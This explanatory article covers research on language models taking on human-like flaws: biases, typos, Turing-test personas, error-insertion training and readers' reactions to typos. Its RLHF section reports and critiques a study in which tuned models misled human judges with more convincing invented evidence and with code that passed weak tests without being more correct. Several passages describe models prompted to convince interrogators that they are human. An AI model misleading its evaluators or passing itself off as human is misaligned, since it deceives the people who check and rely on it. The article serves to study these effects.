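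Finally, one model can show some biases strongly and others hardly at all. Sumita and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge pairs of answers, telling it either that most people preferred the first answer or that they preferred the second. The model followed the supposed majority in both cases for 52% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random choices. An irrelevant remark, such as that one system likes apples, had this effect in only 0.1% of pairs. When they asked the model to answer as most people would, the 52% figure rose to 96%. Any general conclusion about whether tuned models share human biases would therefore depend heavily on which biases researchers test.

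### Errors that raters miss

Ordinary raters miss many factual errors, so RLHF could reward a model for errors that are hard to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one fitted to judgements of such arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. A second model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward was a substitute for the judgement of human raters, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

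People then judged 250 items from each task, with three minutes for an argument and ten for a program, and earned more money for correct verdicts. RLHF raised the share of outputs they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share that were correct. On items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, people accepted the wrong output more often afterwards:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
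|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Less effort by the judges doesn't explain this. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer but ended up supporting the other, and the evidence it invented could be nonsense. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, in one case including statistics. Its programs became harder to read but passed the judges' own tests more often. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. RLHF seems to have removed some recognisably human mistakes here without making the programs more reliable.

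Other researchers later examined the code and found faults in the training setup. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them off after 482, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models didn't receive the story, so they could score only how good an argument sounded. The model could therefore earn a higher reward mainly by guessing and arguing well.

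The critics reran the story experiment with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as the paper's argument would predict. They then used a newer model that could process a whole story, gave both it and the reward model the full text, and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, so the corrected experiment did not support the original claim.

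This casts serious doubt on the story results as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it doesn't fully establish the cause. When the critics put the missing-text faults back and kept their other changes, accuracy dropped a good deal, but they did not again see reward rise while accuracy fell, so the newer model or the reasoning step must also matter. The critics also didn't repeat the human judgements, and nobody has checked whether the corrected version's remaining errors became more convincing, which can happen even when a model becomes more accurate overall.

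The original team replied that cutting off long texts is common practice, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. Raters do face time pressure, but the human judges in the study had the story. The paper also presented its method as standard without mentioning that the reward models lacked the story.

The length limit affects the programming result less. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded it, but even the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect. The programming experiment's weakness is its reward, which depended only on two easy tests and was not learned from human preferences. When Wen's team rewarded correctness in a further experiment, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

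## Models told or trained to make human mistakes

Programmers have also given machines human mistakes on purpose, whereas nobody asked the models in the experiments described so far to be wrong. The idea is older than chatbots. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. In his sample dialogue, the machine is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about 30 seconds, and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) describes Julia, a 1990s chatbot that imitated a human typist by pausing and leaving errors in its messages. For a 1995 contest, another programmer slowed a program's typing so much that one judge had time for only one or two questions, which also left the program fewer chances to blunder.

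Developers can make a language model write with human flaws by prompting it, training it on text that contains errors, or preference-tuning it to sound human. They can also use a simple program to add typos to finished text. These methods differ in how closely the results match people's actual mistakes.

### Asking a model to pass for a person

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's test with 284 participants. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. In the basic prompt, the researchers told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. A longer version added the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture.

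| How often interrogators took the model for the person | GPT-4.5 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 36% | 38% |
| Prompt with persona | 73% | 56% |

Random guessing would give 50%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, managed 23%.

The persona's style rules required the model to leave out full stops at the ends of sentences and apostrophes in contractions, keep most replies under five words, and use some slang, such as "fr" (for real) and "ngl" (not gonna lie). The rules did not require misspellings, but leaving out the apostrophe in "It's far too narrow" produces the faulty "Its" of answer A about the Great Wall. The prompt therefore required one surface error in every contraction, whereas a real teenager would presumably type some apostrophes.

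Some interrogators looked for such signs. Interrogators cited language style more often than any other type of reason for their verdicts, in 27% of games, and one gave the reason "they had a typo". The persona also had limited general knowledge, and interrogators who based their verdict on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Because the persona changed length, tone, knowledge and punctuation at once, the experiment can't show how much the missing apostrophes helped.

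In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) gave a vaguer instruction and counted the misspellings in the resulting texts. In the first of their five studies, people and GPT-4 wrote advice to a friend with relationship problems. Some of the people, and GPT-4 in some cases, were also instructed to write text that readers would take for human writing. New participants then rated each text from 1 (definitely AI) to 5 (definitely human).

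The instruction raised the average rating of GPT-4's texts by 39% and had no clear effect on the ratings of texts written by people. Readers rated a human text above a GPT-4 text about 83% of the time without the instruction and 62% of the time with it. When given the instruction, GPT-4 replaced "dear friend" with "hey", chose more common words and added expressions such as "lol" and "haha".

Its spelling hardly changed. Across the advice texts from the first four studies, including some by GPT-4o, the misspelling rates were:

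| Misspellings per 100 words | Ordinary instructions | Told to sound human |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Models | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Across both conditions, people averaged 0.77 misspellings per 100 words and models averaged 0.12. The texts averaged about 195 words, so a typical person made one or two misspellings, while about four in five model texts would have had none if each error fell in a different text. The models' rate was slightly lower when they were told to sound human, but that difference was not statistically significant.

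Kleinberg and colleagues checked each text against both British and American dictionaries and kept the larger number of errors, so a correct "labour" or "color" could count as a mistake. This inflates all these rates but is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

A general request to sound human therefore made the models' writing more informal without adding careless mistakes. The models might well have misspelled words if the researchers had asked for that, but sounding human didn't require it, because readers barely used misspellings as a clue. The correlation between a text's misspelling rate and its rating was 0.19 under ordinary instructions and 0.07 when the writers were trying to sound human.

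### Training on people's errors

Training data can supply real mistakes, which a prompt can only describe. In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) wanted realistic mistakes because grammar-correction programs learn from pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, and most languages have few such pairs.

The researchers took versions of Llama 2 7B adapted for Estonian, Ukrainian and German and trained each one to turn corrected sentences back into the faulty originals. The number of examples ranged from about 9,000 for Estonian, all written by language learners, to 31,000 for Ukrainian. The trained models then inserted errors into a million correct sentences per language. A second set of models trained on these sentences first, then on the real errors.

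This is supervised fine-tuning with flawed text as the target, so a well-trained model should reproduce each type of error at about its rate in the data. Luhtaru and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which keeps the learned proportions, although they limited each choice to the 50 most probable tokens. They also prompted GPT-3.5 to add mistakes, but at a temperature of 0.1 some types of error never appeared. They then named the missing types in the prompt, added examples and raised the temperature to 1.

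The researchers labelled 100 Estonian sentences from each source to see how closely the errors matched people's, using categories developed for learners' mistakes. They report that the fine-tuned model's errors fit these categories much as human errors do. Errors that a program inserted at random rarely fit any of them. Fitting the categories is a fairly loose standard, though, since two sets of mistakes can contain the same types in very different proportions.

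The correction programs offer an indirect check on how realistic the errors are, because training on realistic errors should help them more. Their score combines the share of their edits that were right with the share of errors they fixed, with more weight on the first. Training on the fine-tuned models' errors raised the score by 2.0 to 2.4 points out of 100, depending on the language, compared with 0.6 to 1.5 for random errors. The models' errors were more useful in all three languages, probably because they were more like real ones, although greater variety might also have helped.

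### Typing errors by rule

A program can imitate typing mistakes without a language model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built one called MULTYPO to test how well models cope with users' typos. It picks a word, then a position in the word, then a type of error. A word's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. The program is more likely to pick positions near the middle or end of the word than those at the start.

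MULTYPO then replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two adjacent letters. It swaps letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands. "Narrow" can become "narrwo", since the right hand types "o" and the left types "w", but it can't become "nrarow", because the left hand types both "a" and "r". After each typo, the program halves the weight of the affected word so the errors spread through the text.

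To test whether the typos looked human, Zhao and colleagues showed people 15 sentences with typos from MULTYPO and 15 with typos from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard. English speakers judged an average of 10.0 of the MULTYPO sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. The keyboard rules also helped in most other languages. Arabic was an exception, with 6.0 for MULTYPO and 6.6 for the simpler program, but that difference could be due to chance.

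The test included no genuine typing errors, so nobody knows how many of those the participants would have called natural. A third of the sentences had typos in about 10% of their words, a third in 40% and a third in 70%. Even 10% is about 13 times the misspelling rate that Kleinberg and colleagues found in people's advice. The judgements are therefore evidence that MULTYPO's typos have a plausible form, but its users must choose a realistic rate themselves. MULTYPO also doesn't cover mistakes of knowledge, such as when someone deliberately types "Its" because they are unsure of the rule.

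### Preference tuning with human-likeness as the goal

Preference tuning can also aim directly for human-like writing. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early attempt. Llama 3 models wrote a conversational and a formal answer to each question, and the researchers labelled the conversational answer as chosen and the formal one as rejected.

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, tried to learn from data what makes a conversation seem human. They started with 557 games from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. GPT-5 guessed which witness was the person in each game and gave its reasons, which the researchers boiled down to a short list of traits. GPT-5 then rated from 1 to 5 how well each trait described each witness, and a regression found the weights that best separated people from machines. The final score uses 16 traits, including these three:

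score = 1.37 × (brief, casual replies) + 0.71 × (small typos and uneven punctuation) + 0.47 × (lowercase texting) + 13 other terms − 2.66

The score estimates the logarithm of the odds that the witness is a person, so one extra point on the typo rating about doubles the estimated odds (e^0.71 ≈ 2.03). Slang has a weight of −0.22, even though GPT-5 had named it as a sign of a human, possibly because Jones and Bergen had used the persona to tell the models to use slang, so slang no longer distinguished people from models.

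The researchers used the score to train simulated patients, which medical staff can use to practise difficult conversations. They had eight language models play 1,800 invented patients, then used the score to pick the preferred dialogue in each pair. With 7,175 such pairs, they used DPO to tune seven open models that had already been trained as assistants. DPO on ordinary preference pairs had made a Llama model sound less human on the HumT scale, so the method can make a model sound more or less human, depending on the pairs.

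Finally, 69 people played the doctor, chatted with two simulated patients at a time and judged which seemed more human. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B won 61.8% of its comparisons, the original version 53.6%, and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%. These percentages include both Qwen models' wins against GPT-4o-mini, so they exaggerate how well the tuned version did against the original. Its Elo rating was 37 points higher than the original's, which implies that people would pick it over the original about 55% of the time. The totals imply that only 108 comparisons were directly between the two versions, so a lead this small could easily be chance.

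It is also unclear whether the tuned model learned to make typos. Its ratings shifted most towards brief, casual replies, the trait with the largest weight. DPO learns from the dialogues in the pairs, and these came from the kind of assistant that rarely misspells words even when trying to sound human. If hardly any of the dialogues contained typos, the weight on typos had little effect.

### What readers infer from a typo

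Whether a deliberate typo works depends on how readers interpret it. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* reports an experiment in which 217 people rated pairs of tweets that differed only in the spelling of one word. Unconventional spelling lowered the average formality rating from 66 to 22 out of 100 and the carefulness rating from 75 to 33. It also lowered the writer's estimated age from 33 to 22.

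Readers take a slip as a sign of haste and a playful respelling as a sign of a relaxed writer. When the researchers swapped two letters in "I'm available today", its formality rating fell from 67 to 45 and its carefulness rating from 78 to 26. Readers rated "2day will be better" as very informal but still moderately careful. These reactions are probably stronger than in ordinary reading, because the researchers underlined the words and explained that they were studying spelling.

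Typos don't reliably make a chatbot seem human. Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018), in *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot*, found that typos made a chatbot seem less human. Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, had 228 people book an electric bicycle through a chatbot, which in some conditions made errors modelled on human typos. The errors did not make the chatbot seem more human or improve ratings of the service, and participants blamed the developer for them in their comments. According to *Beyond Words* (2025), most earlier studies also found that typing errors make a chatbot seem less human.

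A chatbot can seem more human when it makes typos and corrects them. In *Imperfectly Human*, Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024) had 385 people chat with "Angela", a scripted chatbot. In one condition, Angela typed "helo", followed by "*help", and later made and corrected a second typo. People rated this version's humanness at 3.99 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.27 for the version without typos. In another experiment, people chatted with real research assistants, and corrected typos raised the assistants' rating from 3.58 to 4.31. The chatbot with corrected typos was therefore rated more human than real people who made none, although the two ratings come from different experiments.

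In a later experiment, agents who corrected a typo also seemed more human than agents who left it uncorrected. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that a correction shows the writer is following the conversation and cares how they come across. The effect was weaker but still present when people knew whether the agent was a chatbot or a person. Finished essays and answers usually contain no visible corrections, so the studies of uncorrected typos apply better to them.

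Hindi (2026), in *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?*, quotes Nicole Ellison, an expert on online communication, who suggests that a typo may now show that the writer cared enough to write the text personally. This is plausible because people now expect machines to spell perfectly, whereas in 2018 most people knew chatbots as clumsy programs, and a typo could look like another malfunction. But the readers in Kleinberg and colleagues' studies had seen modern chatbots and still paid little attention to misspellings. Repeating the 2018 and 2021 experiments with today's users would show whether the inference has reversed.

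### Telling imitation from drift

Four questions help distinguish deliberate imitation from stylistic drift. Who chose the flaw? What distribution is it meant to match? Does it stop when the request for it stops? Is success measured by resemblance to people or by raters' approval?

Suppose a model with Jones and Bergen's persona answers the question about the Wall with "nah its way too thin". The reply succeeds if the interrogator takes the model for a person. The apostrophe is missing because the researchers wrote a rule into the persona to leave it out. They meant the rule to match how a certain kind of teenager writes, though they did not measure how often such teenagers leave apostrophes out. If they remove the persona from the prompt, the model no longer has the rule, because its parameters never changed.

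Suppose a model has learned from its reward to begin answers with "Great question!" Nobody chose the phrase or set out to match how often people say it. Training favours whatever scores well with raters or a reward model, whether or not people talk that way. Because the habit is in the parameters, changing the prompt may not remove it. Similarly, ChatGPT's references to goblins also appeared outside the personality setting where a reward had favoured them.

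The tests don't always agree. Luhtaru and colleagues deliberately trained their models to insert errors, but the models keep doing so after training ends, as a model with an unplanned habit would. For a trained flaw, the equivalent of withdrawing the request is retraining the model without the flawed examples or the reward for human-likeness. Resemblance to human error doesn't show that a flaw was deliberate, since tuned models can show human-like biases that nobody requested. Knowing who chose the flaw settles most cases, but outsiders often can't find this out without the developer's records.

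The last test is also less clear-cut than it looks. Interrogators in a Turing test and raters in preference tuning both compare two texts and pick one. They answer different questions, so a typo that makes a witness seem human to an interrogator may make an answer seem careless to a rater. But both judge the text by their impression of it, and neither measures how closely it matches human writing. A perfect imitation of the human witnesses would win 50% of games, but GPT-4.5 won 73%, so it fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real people did.

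Training on verdicts like these could therefore make a model show the traits people associate with humans more strongly than humans do. HAL is vulnerable to this because its score can keep rising after a trait passes the human average. If brief replies always raise the score, a simulated patient may end up terser than any real one. Deliberate imitation would then have caused stylistic drift, which the researchers could detect only by comparing the model's writing with that of real patients.

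### When a model picks up its user's spelling

Suppose a user types "can u see the great wall from the moon lol" and the model replies "nope, its too thin for u to see". The user set an example of casual spelling but didn't ask the model to follow it. The developer may have wanted the model to match its users' tone, or may never have thought about it.

The other tests are inconclusive. The spelling matches the user's last few messages, a much narrower target than human writing in general. The matching presumably stops when the user starts a new conversation in standard English, as it would if a prompt had caused it. Next-token training alone could also explain the reply, because casual messages in web text tend to get casual answers. Raters might then strengthen the tendency if they find matching replies friendly, or weaken it if they find them sloppy.

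*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* notes that researchers disagree about how far models should adapt their style or dialect to their users. A model's casual reply to a casual message is deliberate imitation if the developer trained the model to adapt, drift if preference tuning unintentionally strengthened the tendency, and ordinary imitation of the context if the base model does it just as often. The closest evidence favours the last explanation, since the tuned models that Blevins and colleagues tested generally matched the other speaker less than base models did, though spelling may behave differently.

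The kind of spelling a model copies could help distinguish between these explanations. People write "u" and "lol" on purpose but "certianly" by accident. A model that has learned to match a user's tone should copy the deliberate spellings and spell "certainly" correctly, while one that continues the pattern of the text might copy both. Researchers could give successive checkpoints three versions of the same questions, written in standard English, with casual respellings and with swapped letters, then count each kind of spelling in the replies. If only casual respellings became more common after preference tuning, a reward for matching the user's tone would be the likely cause. If swapped letters also became more common, tuning would be making the model copy real mistakes.
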